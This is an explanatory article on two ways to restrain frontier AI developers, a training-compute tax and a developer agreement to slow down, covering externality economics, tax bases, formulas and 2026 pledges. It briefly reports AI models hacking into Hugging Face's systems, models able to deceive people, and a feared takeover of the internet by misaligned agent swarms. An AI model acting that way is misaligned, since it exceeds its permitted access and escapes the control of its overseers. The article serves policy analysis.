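# Taxing training compute or agreeing to slow down: two ways to restrain frontier AI developers

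## Why AI developers may go too fast, and two ways to slow them

A compute tax and a restraint agreement are two proposed ways of slowing the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The tax would charge every developer the same rate for each unit of computing work used to build a model. Under the agreement, competing developers would limit how fast they improve their systems' capabilities. Both proposals stem from a worry that long predates AI, that competing firms can each make a sensible choice and together move at a speed that is bad for everyone else and sometimes for the firms too.

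### The developers and their compute

"Compute" is the industry's word for computing work and for the chips, data centres and electricity behind it. A handful of companies use an enormous amount of it. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, covers five American developers: OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. Its median estimates for December 2025, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, range from 1.74 million at OpenAI to 615,000 at SpaceXAI, with 1.58 million at Google DeepMind and 1.19 million at Anthropic. The uncertainty is large: DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere between 1 million and 2.5 million.

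A frontier developer, or frontier lab, is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) counts the leading Chinese labs as frontier developers in principle because their models compete globally, even though they have less compute.

A lab can use its chips for inference, capability research or safety research. Inference means running finished models for customers, for example to answer questions or write code. Capability research trains stronger models and tests better methods, while safety research tries to make models less likely to cause harm. The economist Li Gan (2026) stresses in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that these uses compete, since an hour of chip time spent on safety neither earns money from customers nor advances the frontier.

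Only some information about how labs divide their compute is public. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025. Anthropic devotes a much larger share to research. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. At most 27 percent of that went to serving paying customers, down from 44 percent a year earlier, and at least 66 percent went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. In a sample week in July, only about 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute went to safety work, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the company counted work that helped safety and capability equally as capability work, but the evidence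 is limited to one week and relies on the company's own labels.

Training compute is the compute used to build a model, as opposed to running it for customers. Research compute is all the compute used to improve capabilities, and most of it never goes into a released model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which about $500 million paid for the final runs that produced released models. At two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, final runs accounted for 12 and 23 percent of R&D compute spending, respectively. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. A tax on final runs alone would therefore miss most of the spending that makes models better.

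### Why a private choice can be too fast

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides. In the textbook example, a factory owner weighs wages, coal and sales when deciding how much to produce, but ignores the soot that the factory's smoke leaves on the neighbours' washing, because the neighbours bear that cost. A column in The National traces the idea to the British economist Arthur Cecil Pigou and applies it to AI companies. It cautions that anyone could see the smoke and identify the chimney, but nobody can yet measure what a future AI system might do.

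Some AI harms already fall on people outside the company that built the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a system that can produce fake intimate images of real people, which harms the victims without showing up in the developer's accounts. But the debate about speed is driven by the risk of a catastrophe, such as people losing control of a powerful system. Economists describe that risk with a hazard, the chance per month of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet. In the model in Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a catastrophe at any one lab destroys the future business of all of them. With three equal labs, a lab that speeds up therefore considers only a third of the loss that its extra risk imposes on the industry, and none of the public's loss.

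Developers may also go too fast because of business stealing, the part of a firm's gain that is only a loss to its rivals. Suppose two cafés on the same street both open at seven. One begins to open at six and takes the other's early customers, so the other opens at six too. Now both pay an extra hour's wages to sell much the same coffee to much the same people. Both owners would be better off without business stealing, even though it harms no bystanders in this case.

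Frontier AI resembles a race for a prize if customers, investors and staff flock to whichever lab is ahead. Gan treats commercial leadership as a prize that some lab wins however fast they all move. A lab improves its odds by arriving a month before its rivals, but if every lab arrives a month earlier, nobody's odds change. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes a similar incentive, since each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Such incentives can make firms race towards an outcome they would rather avoid. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to build artificial general intelligence, roughly a system as capable as people across the board. With enough firms in the model, all of them race even though each expects success to leave it worse off.

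### Why it can be too slow

Two further forces push the other way, and any case for slowing down has to reckon with them.

Market power is the ability to profit by supplying less and charging more. The owner of a village's only ferry, for example, may earn more from four full crossings at a high fare than from ten at a low one, so some people stay home even though they would gladly have paid the cost of their crossing. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) analyzes the equivalent case for AI, in which a monopolist producer restricts output and slows the transition to AI, and the economy produces less than it would under competition.

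The other force, which can arise without a monopoly, is that firms collect only part of the benefit they create. A bus company that charges two pounds for a late ride worth ten to each passenger may cancel a service that was well worth running, because it counts only the fares. Similarly, a lab that speeds up the release of a model useful for medical research collects fees, but patients get most of the benefit. Other firms may also learn from its discoveries without paying. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, includes an optional correction that cuts the return on research to mimic a market where firms ignore the benefits their findings bring to others.

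### Three paces

So whether a developer goes too fast or too slow depends on whose gains and losses are counted. The table illustrates this with invented figures. One of three developers is considering whether to bring its next model forward by a month.

| Effect of the faster month | That developer | All three developers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales to new customers | +10 | +10 | +10 |
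| Customers won from the two rivals | +30 | +30 | +30 |
| Greater risk to its own business | −15 | −15 | −15 |
| Customers the rivals lose | | −30 | −30 |
| Greater risk to the rivals' businesses | | −30 | −30 |
| What customers gain beyond the price they pay | | | +20 |
| Greater risk to everyone else | | | −60 |
| Sum | +25 | −35 | −75 |

The developer goes ahead when it decides alone, but the three developers deciding together would not, and neither would society. Repeating this decision every month leads to three different speeds. The racing pace results when each developer chooses for itself. The joint-profit pace maximises the developers' combined profit. The socially best pace maximises total gains minus total harms, counting everyone.

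In general the three differ, and the order of the last two is not fixed. If customers gained 100 instead of 20 and the risk to everyone else were 20 instead of 60, society's sum would be +45 but the developers' joint sum would still be −35. Developers acting together would then turn down a month that would benefit everyone else overall. Their joint sum also leaves out a temptation that market power would add, to hold back the new model and keep charging high prices for the old one. Gan makes the same qualification about his own benchmark, which counts neither customers' benefits nor losses outside the labs. Under his illustrative assumptions, three competing labs get through a critical stretch of development in 18 months, and would take 69 if they maximised joint profit. That slower pace is best for the industry but may not be best for the public.

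Competition does not always make AI developers go fast. Fudenberg and Koh find that two firms that watch each other will hold back without any contract if the danger to their own profits is great enough, and that racing is an equilibrium only at lower levels of danger. Slowing down is not always safer, either. A capable model already in use carries some risk every month, so a delay in which nobody learns anything about safety only prolongs exposure to that risk. In Gan's model, delay helps because safety knowledge builds up in the meantime, and without that learning, slowing down makes things worse.

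### A price or a pact

A tax and an agreement act on different parts of this decision. A tax raises the price of going faster but leaves the choice to each developer. In the example, a charge of 20 on the compute needed for the faster month would change nothing, because the developer would still gain 5 after paying it. A charge of 30 would deter the developer. A rival that stood to gain more than 30 from the same month might still pay the charge and go ahead, as the tax allows.

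A Pigouvian tax charges a decision-maker for the harm its decision does to others. Here the developer ignores 30 of lost business and 30 of added risk for its rivals, and 60 of risk to everyone else. It also ignores 20 of benefit to customers, so the net harm to others is 100. A tax of 100 lowers the developer's own sum from +25 to −75, the same as society's. The developer then makes the right decision without anyone telling it how fast to go, but whoever sets the tax has to know that the net harm is 100.

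An agreement leaves the price of compute alone and has the developers choose their pace together. They might settle on a common share of compute for research or a minimum time between models. Because the rivals take part, the agreement accounts for their two entries. Customers and bystanders do not take part, so their entries stay out of the sum unless a government adds them. Any developer that breaks the agreement alone still gains its 25, which is why Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to hold the joint-profit pace would not last. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes the starting position as one in which each company can slow itself but not the others.

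### September 2026

Economists had most of these ideas long before anyone needed them for AI. The question became urgent when AI began to speed up its own development. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work, up from almost none at the start of the year (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). OpenAI had meanwhile paused some training after its models hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited both trends when he called for a coordinated slowdown (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026), and other leading developers soon backed the idea in some form. President Trump dismissed fears about AI as a hoax. In late September, six companies signed a White House accord that provides for safety audits but doesn't limit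 the speed of development. In early November, an independent monitoring group found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before (Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026).

### Where the positions part

People who accept everything above still disagree about what to do, and much of the disagreement is over facts, such as how much a tax would slow developers. That depends on how much less compute they would use if it cost more, and how much progress they would lose as a result. Gan assumes that halving research compute slows research by only about 30 percent. Anthropic's customers already want more compute than the company can supply, so a tax on training might quickly shift chips to serving them, but a lab that expects to win an enormous market may just pay the tax.

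Both remedies are hard to enforce. Labs run their chips as one pool, and some safety research also makes models more capable, so an inspector who can count the chips may still not know what the work was for. An agreement also raises concerns about cartels. Competitors who jointly promise to slow down for safety look much like competitors restricting supply to raise prices, and the pace that maximizes their joint profits can be slower than the pace that is best for society.

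A national rule does not bind every developer. Development can move to those it does not bind, or continue among them, which is known as leakage. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that taxes on data centres encourage firms to move their computing to places that tax it less. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that the five American labs together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, which leaves room for leakage. Models that anyone can download trailed the best closed ones by only about four months in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

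Combining the tax with an agreement could slow developers too much. The tax of 100 in the example includes 60 for the losses of rivals, which developers who have agreed to act together already take into account. Charging them for those losses again could stop a month's progress that was worth having. This matters less if nearly all the harm falls on people outside the industry, because the double charge is then small compared with the harm the developers would otherwise ignore.

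## The case for taxing training compute

A compute tax charges a developer for harm to others that it would otherwise ignore. This gives the developer a financial reason to use less compute, even if it does not care about the public or share the regulator's fears.

The tax also works without trust among rivals. A lab that would like to slow down cannot be sure that its rivals will follow, even if they promise to. Under a tax, each lab pays more for its next unit of compute whatever its rivals do, and knows that they face the same increase.

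A tax lets the people who know the work choose what to cut. Suppose two labs each plan an experiment that needs the same amount of compute, and one experiment is worth 40 more than it costs while the other is worth 5 more. A tax of 10 on that compute would stop the second experiment but not the first. An order to both labs to cut back equally would cut into both.

Under a tax, newcomers would pay the same rate as Google, whereas under an agreement somebody would have to decide what to do about a company that appears after the signing. The burden would still not be quite equal, because the established labs trained their present models before any tax, while a newcomer would pay on all the compute it needs to catch up. The same amount of compute also does not always do the same harm. A thousand drivers emit about a thousand times the carbon of one, but the first lab to reach a new level of capability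 probably adds more danger than the fifth lab to match it. A tax that began only near the size of the largest existing models would charge the leaders more accurately, but somebody would have to keep updating the threshold.

A tax on compute would also raise money from developers that make no profit. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax for this reason. A 10 percent tax on the compute that Anthropic bought for training, research and its own use of its models in the first half of 2026 would have raised about $590 million if the company had not cut back in response. By comparison, Congress gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology at least $55 million for AI research for all of fiscal year 2026, with up to $10 million for the federal centre that works on AI standards, according to *Taxing Artificial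 Intelligence*.

Tax revenue could pay for the inspectors and testing laboratories that other AI regulation needs, much as fees on American tobacco companies help fund tobacco regulation. But revenue from a compute tax would go into the general budget unless the law earmarked it. A tax also has a procedural advantage in the United States, because Congress can pass one by simple majority through budget reconciliation, while most other regulation needs enough Senate votes to overcome a filibuster.

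### Choosing what to count

A corrective tax should fall on something that officials can measure, that is closely tied to the harm, and that the payer can reduce. "Taxing AI" could mean taxing at least five things, and each would give developers a different way to lower their bill.

| Tax base | What the charge falls on | How a developer could lower its bill |
|---|---|---|
| Operations in a training run | The arithmetic behind one released model | Train a smaller model, or shift work into experiments |
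| All research compute | Final runs, experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models | Do less research, or label it as something else |
| Chips | Every chip it owns, busy or idle | Buy fewer chips, or rent them from someone untaxed |
| Data centres | Buildings, electricity or water | Install more efficient chips, or build elsewhere |
| Tokens sold | The units of text and other output that customers buy | Sell less, and put the chips to work on research |

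Taxing research compute would target capability growth most directly. A tax on final runs alone would leave a lab free to spend more on experiments, including experiments on making the final run cheaper. A tax on research compute would also cover the compute that labs now use to run finished models as researchers, which improves capabilities even when no model is in training. However, a customer's coding agent does much the same arithmetic on the same chips, so the tax would depend on the purpose of the work, which is hard to audit.

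A tax on research would also fall on safety research unless the law exempted it, and an exemption would give every lab a reason to describe its experiments as safety work.

A simpler tax would ignore purpose and count every operation. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) lists the number of floating-point operations each company uses, the standard measure of computing work, as a possible base for a Pigouvian tax. Such a tax is meant to penalise waste, and it would charge a hospital's use of a model at the same rate as a lab's attempt to build a stronger one. Electricity is even easier to measure because utilities already meter it, but a lab could lower its tax bill without slowing its research by switching to chips that do more computing per unit of power.

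A tax on tokens is the worst fit for slowing development. Serving paying customers takes up only a minority of Anthropic's compute, so a token tax would miss most of it. The tax would also make serving customers less profitable, which would make research a relatively better use of each chip. It might still slow the race a little by shrinking the market that developers are competing for.

Whatever its base, the tax needs a threshold below which training is exempt. Many small companies train an existing model a little further for their own purposes. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* warns that taxing all training would push them towards unadapted models and discourage useful work that doesn't advance the frontier.

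### Owning equipment and using it

*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) distinguishes stock taxes, which are charged on owning equipment, from flow taxes, which are charged on what the equipment does. A yearly fee for each chip is a stock tax, and a fee for each token produced is a flow tax. The blog post *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* makes the same distinction and treats the stock version as the most common proposal.

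Once a lab has bought its chips, a yearly fee on them is the same whether the lab trains a model, serves customers or leaves the chips idle, so the fee slows research only by making the lab buy fewer chips in future. A charge on each hour of research computing would give the lab an immediate reason to move chips from research to serving customers.

Korinek and Lockwood recommend nearly the opposite of a training tax. They favour taxing the final consumption of AI services while people remain the economy's main consumers. They reserve compute taxes mainly for a later stage, when autonomous AI systems absorb much of the economy's output for their own ends, and would exempt AI development even then. Although training compute is a flow, they would leave it untaxed because it goes into making a product.

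Their reason is a result that the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved in 1971. If a government taxes a baker's oven, the baker makes do with a worse one, and everyone gets less bread for the same tax revenue. A tax on the bread gives the baker no reason to choose a worse oven. The argument assumes that the oven harms no one else. Korinek and Lockwood say they are studying how to raise revenue, and they set aside taxes meant to make developers pay for existential risk or other harms. In their summary of general tax principles, they accept that taxing harmful side effects can make an economy more efficient, though they expect it to raise little money. Their case against taxing training therefore applies only to taxes meant to raise revenue.

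Many supporters of AI taxes have other goals. ITEP, an American tax research group, separates taxes that would share AI's gains, taxes that would price specific harms and taxes that would give the public a stake in AI companies. Much of the debate is about jobs. The Nobel laureate Simon Johnson, whom the Cato Institute (2026) quotes and disagrees with, considers a compute tax a sensible way to slow automation. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* counts people who hope to slow job losses as one of two camps behind the tax. But slowing automation means slowing the spread of AI through offices and factories, and a lab could keep training stronger models at full speed in the meantime.

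A tax cannot serve all these aims at once. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, observe that an AI tax that raises a lot of money probably slows AI very little, while one that slows AI sharply shrinks its own base. In the earlier example of the faster month, the lower charge would raise money without changing anything, and the higher charge would prevent the faster month and so raise nothing. That would be a failure for a finance ministry but a success for a ministry worried about catastrophe. The $590 million figure above therefore applies to a tax that doesn't slow Anthropic.

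### A levy, a matchmaker and a tax credit

Few proposals get as far as a formula. One design for a levy on large training runs, which aims expressly to slow progress towards artificial general intelligence, multiplies the size of the model by the amount of data that goes into it:

tax = rate × parameters × bytes of training data − allowance (never less than zero)

Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts. With no allowance, a tax of about 1.27 × 10⁻¹⁶ dollars per parameter per byte of training data would come to $1 billion for a language model with 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of text. For a model that detects skin cancer, with 800,000 parameters and 7.2 gigabytes of images, it would come to 73 cents. A developer that trained an existing model further would owe the tax on the new total minus the tax on the earlier training, so it could not save money by adding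 the data in stages.

A steeper formula, in which the tax rises exponentially with size, would tax small models even less, but it would also be fragile. Suppose officials set a prohibitive tax of $1 trillion at the size they think dangerous, and then someone finds a way to reach the same capability with half the parameters. The tax on that smaller model would still be $500 billion under the simple formula, but it might be almost nothing under the steep one.

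The number of operations in a training run grows roughly with parameters times data, so this levy is close to a tax on operations in final runs and, like that tax, misses experiments. Data is also hard to count when models generate part of their own training material.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes charging pairs of labs for the speed they gain by pooling compute, data or research findings. An intermediary, the matchmaker, would find labs suitable partners and settle the terms. It would add a fee equal to the expected harm from the time lost when both labs speed up, and spend the fee on alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.

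The fee comes from a simple model of safety. After τ years of safety work at a learning rate λ, the chance that a new system is safe is 1 − e^(−λτ), so each year lost lowers that chance by about λe^(−λτ). A deal that multiplies the labs' value by k, when their value otherwise grows at a rate μ, saves the two of them a combined 2(k − 1)/μ years. If D is the damage from an unsafe system, then:

fee = D × λe^(−λτ) × 2(k − 1)/μ

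In an invented example, the labs have five years of safety work at a learning rate of 0.2 a year, the deal raises their value by 5 percent, that value grows by 50 percent a year, and an unsafe system would do $1 trillion of damage. The fee is then about $15 billion.

A fee that high is a weakness because participation is voluntary, and labs will use the matchmaker only if it charges less than they would spend finding a partner and settling a deal themselves. Kapelko assumes that this cost is large, but it is hard to believe that negotiations would cost $15 billion. The fee also rises with the danger, while a lab that speeds up alone pays nothing.

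Kapelko warns that if too much of the fund's money goes to work that also makes models more capable, the race speeds up faster than safety improves, and a bigger fund cannot fix it. In a stricter version of the model, any such leakage eventually has this effect if the fund keeps growing. The same goes for a compute tax whose revenue pays for safety research, because badly chosen grants could undo part of the delay the tax had created.

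Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, in *Racing to Safety*, a 2026 article in the SMU Law Review, would use the tax code to steer developers, but without taxing compute. They say labs invest tens to hundreds of times more in making systems powerful than in making them safe. They also think ordinary regulation has little chance in Washington, because politicians think it would handicap only American companies. So they propose a tax credit for safety research, incentives for customers who choose secure products, and a rule that takes tax benefits back from unsafe developers and spends the money on public safety work.

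A tax credit for safety research would probably be easier to pass than a tax on training, but it addresses a different problem. It makes safety research cheaper without making faster development more expensive. A lab with no profits would gain nothing from an ordinary credit against income tax, so the government would have to pay the credit in cash. The government would also have to distinguish safety research from capability research, as it would if it exempted safety research from a compute tax.

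### Setting a rate when nobody agrees on the harm

The main objection to taxing training compute is that a Pigouvian tax needs an estimate of the harm, and nobody has a reliable one. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award for their work on AI, but Hinton left Google so that he could speak openly about AI's threat to humanity, while LeCun thinks such fears are overblown. If one official puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 percent and another at 0.1 percent, their correct tax rates differ tenfold. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* suggests that a government can deliberately set a low rate, which limits the damage from a mistake and still raises money. But a rate that is too low may not slow any developers down.

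Developers may also know things about their systems that the regulator does not, which would be manageable if both judged the risks alike. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies the harder case, in which the developer is more optimistic than the regulator and the regulator cannot see how optimistic. The paper models the release of an AI system to users, not its training. A single developer can release its system to everyone at once, or try it on a limited group first and then either release it more widely or withdraw it.

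One way to tax a developer is to bill it for harm after the harm occurs. If the developer and the regulator agree about the expected harm, this works because the developer expects to pay for all of it. But a more optimistic developer expects a smaller bill. In the earlier example, the faster month is worth 25 to the developer. If the regulator expects that month to cause a net harm of 100 to others but the developer expects 10, the developer goes ahead, because 25 is more than 10. Limited liability adds to the problem. A company cannot pay out more than it has, so even a developer that agrees with the regulator will ignore the part of a catastrophe that it could never pay for.

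A compute tax removes much of this trouble by charging the 100 in advance, so the developer pays the regulator's estimate whatever its own beliefs. Two gaps remain. The first is that the developer also bears some of the risk and may underestimate it. In the table, it put the added risk to its own business at 15. A developer that put it at a tenth of that, 1.5, would see a private gain of 38.5 instead of 25, and a tax of 100 would then be 13.5 too low. The tax would still stop the month in this example, but not in one where the private gain was already close to the tax.

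The other gap concerns trials. An optimistic developer expects good news from a trial, so it overrates the value of a large one and exposes too many people to the system. In principle the regulator could close both gaps by adjusting the tax to each developer's beliefs. But then every developer would claim to be a pessimist, because pessimists would pay less. So the regulator has to set one rate for everyone, which is too low for the most optimistic developers and too high for the rest.

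Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage rule instead. If the possible harm is small, the regulator lets the developer release the system at once. If it is large, the regulator caps the number of people in a trial, studies the results, and then either allows full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. The regulator does not need to know the developer's beliefs to set the cap, because any developer at least as optimistic as the regulator wants a trial at least that large and so fills the cap. Anthropic voluntarily did something similar in April 2026, when it limited the release of its Claude Mythos model to learn about the risks.

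The result weakens the case for taxes less than it seems to. Even in this model, a tax leads to the right final decision, because the regulator can charge nothing for a beneficial system and take all the revenue from a harmful one. But the trial ends up the wrong size. Guerreiro and colleagues also find that billing developers after the event works well where developers know much more than regulators, the two sides mostly agree about risk, and the law can make developers pay. They measure success by the regulator's beliefs, so if the optimists are right, both the testing rule and the tax are too strict.

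The rule needs adapting for training. A trial is useful because it is small and reversible, whereas a powerful model could do harm on the developer's own network before any outsider uses it. The nearest equivalent would be to permit training up to a certain scale, test the model, and permit the next step only if the results are good. That would be a direct legal limit, but a tax could operate alongside it. The tax would discourage speed in general, and the test results would determine whether a particular model should go further.

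### What governments have taken up

By late 2026 lawmakers had proposed taxes on many things connected with training, but hardly any on training itself. Virginia's legislature approved what appears to be the first American tax on the electricity that data centres use, and Ohio and Utah moved to limit their tax breaks for data centres or attach conditions to them. These measures respond to data centres' effects on nearby communities. Ramzanali's October list of 34 local, state and federal tax options includes no tax on the compute used to train a model.

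Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (June 2026) described progressive proposals ranging from taxes on tokens to a tax on data centres' energy use. That month Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would require large AI companies to make a one-time transfer of stock to a public fund. The idea came from two legal scholars, who explain in LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* that they wanted the public to have a voice inside the companies as well as a share of the money. Senator Ron Wyden has proposed a new tax on data centres to help affected workers and communities. Senator Mark Warner's bill would make tax benefits for data centres depend on standards for efficiency and sustainability.

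The bills that deal with dangerous AI propose measures other than taxes. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) lists audits of developers, a power for the commerce secretary to suspend development, compulsory shutdown mechanisms and a proposed ban on superintelligence. So the lawmakers who want to tax AI are mostly seeking money or relief for workers and neighbours, while those who want to restrain the frontier labs propose orders and prohibitions.

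Other countries had got no further by May, when Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) reported that governments were struggling even to define what they would tax. In the United States, Democrats won majorities in Congress in November, while the White House remained Republican. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects bills on data centres and the safety of frontier models, but considers the scope and timing of any new laws uncertain.

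## The case for an agreement among developers to slow down

To set a compute tax, officials must put a monetary value on a danger that experts disagree about. Supporters of an agreement don't need that estimate, because they start from the claim that each developer would go slower if its rivals did too. Several developers now say this about themselves.

### From collusion to pacing

The economist James Miller made an early version of the argument in *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*. Miller, who wrote a free-market textbook, normally trusts competition to turn self-interest to good use, as when a baker profits by making better bread. He makes an exception for superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than people, because he thinks the race to build it will probably kill everyone. Rivals overtake any firm that slows down, and a worker who refuses to do capability research changes little because somebody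 nearly as good takes the job.

Adam Smith complained that people in the same trade seldom meet without plotting to raise prices. Miller would use that tendency to slow AI development by letting the existing firms collude. They would earn higher profits and innovate less. The lost innovation is the usual objection to a cartel, but here it is his aim. He admits that the firms might grow too powerful, or even use their position to take over the world. One reader of the essay replied that every member of the cartel would have a large incentive to defect. Another asked why the head of an AI firm who valued survival would keep spending the firm's resources on capabilities.

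Amodei heads such a firm, and his essay of 12 September 2026 sets out how a shared slowdown might work. He writes that he saw little sense in the idea in 2023, when others called for a pause, because the models of that time could not deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying them would have taught researchers little about dangerous AI. Current models do misbehave, which gives researchers plenty to work on. He believes that an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of capability, would greatly reduce the risk. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers).

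Amodei wants developers to slow down without stopping training. His plan begins with outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, working inside each frontier company. According to The Indian Express, they would have desks, access badges, company laptops and roughly the same permissions as the company's own risk staff. They would check that the company does what it claims, working alongside its employees as some bank supervisors do at banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei expects some of this to need government help for legal reasons, but he wants companies to start on voluntary standards at once because laws take time.

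The last part of the plan is a set of deals with authoritarian governments, above all China's. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes the deals Amodei has in mind. A ban on using AI to make biological weapons would be the easiest to agree on, and compulsory testing before release would be harder. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves, would be the hardest. He compares such a limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers and left each side with its deterrent.

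The four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within a nine-hour span, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too, and added that his company did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. Elon Musk, whose companies include SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". Sharma (2026), in *From AI race to AI brakes*, reports that Musk also reshared his proposal that rivals examine one another's models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work, and pointed to his plan for an industry body that would test frontier models.

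None of the replies in The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* gave a figure for the pace, and their concrete offers were about testing and access. OpenAI needed no agreement to pause training of its GPT-6 Astra model for a little over two weeks. The investor David Sacks asked why the companies needed government at all, since the easiest way not to build superintelligence was to agree not to build it. Altman's remark about the antitrust exemption lends Sacks's question some support. Amodei can answer that a promise nobody can check is worth little, which is why his plan begins with the evaluators.

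### What the companies signed

On 29 September, seventeen days after the essay, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed an accord. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text. Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to make sure the models do not hack into other systems. Under the accord, an internal team checks that this monitoring works, an independent outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed. The companies will also meet regularly to update their safety standards.

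The accord does not limit the speed of development and carries no penalties. It also names no common auditor or single method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, and companies need not publish what their auditors find. It is voluntary, although its text allows that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

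The promises may still have some legal weight. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* explains that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection and competition agency, might punish a company that breaks a public commitment. That could help enforce the audits, but not a pace of development, because nobody promised one.

A second pledge followed in November. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, joined six governments in the "Paris call for AI safety and security". The companies agreed to permit some independent testing, give early warning of trouble and shut systems down when they go wrong. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments have not signed, and it is unclear how anyone would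 enforce the terms. The terms BetaKit describes also include no speed limit. The developers have endorsed slowing down and signed two documents about safety, but the case for a shared limit on speed is still theoretical.

### What a month of delay is worth

Gan offers the most detailed version of that theory. In his model, three equal labs pass through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to use for capability research and keeps that share throughout. Safety research gets a fixed 5 percent, and customers get the rest.

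The danger comes partly from models already in use and partly from each step up to a stronger, untried model. Safety knowledge reduces both dangers. A year of safety research at the assumed rate cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been. Delay allows time for this research, but it also prolongs exposure to existing models.

Gan calls the net benefit the value of a month, V. It is how much one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard, which is the sum of the monthly hazards over the whole takeoff. If V is 1 percent, a month's delay lowers that sum by 0.01. In his main scenario, V rises as the labs go faster. They speed up until V reaches the level at which they would rather wait than save another month, which he calls the hurdle.

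Suppose a common rule binds all the labs. Delay then costs them only time, because their profits arrive later and one of them still wins commercial leadership. The cost is r, the rate at which a profit loses value for each month it has to wait, which Gan sets at 0.25 percent. The labs together accept a month's delay if:

V ≥ r

A lab deciding alone does a different sum. It counts only its own part of the hazard, 1/N, where N is the number of labs. It also worries about losing the prize of leadership. Two more symbols describe that worry:

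- κ (kappa) measures how much a head start helps. Gan's value is 0.075 a month, so a lab that is a year ahead has 2.5 times the odds of a given rival.
- π (pi, here unrelated to circles) is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. Gan sets it at 0.5, which with three labs makes the prize worth three times the business that each lab keeps whether it wins or not.

Take three labs that are level, each with one chance in three. A month's head start raises a lab's chance by about 1.7 percentage points. If its ordinary business is worth 1, the prize is worth 3 and the lab expects 2 in total, so the extra chance is worth 0.05, or 2.5 percent of what it expects. Adding the 0.25 percent for earlier profits gives 2.75 percent. But the lab bears only a third of the hazard, so the total hazard saved must be three times as large, about 8.3 percent, before waiting pays. In general, a racing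 lab accepts a month's delay if:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

With Gan's numbers, the right-hand side is 0.75 percent plus 7.5 percent, or about 8.3 percent. The economic case for an agreement holds if a month of delay is worth between 0.25 and 8.3 percent, because the three labs would then choose the delay together but each would refuse it alone.

| Who decides, and how | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
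|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
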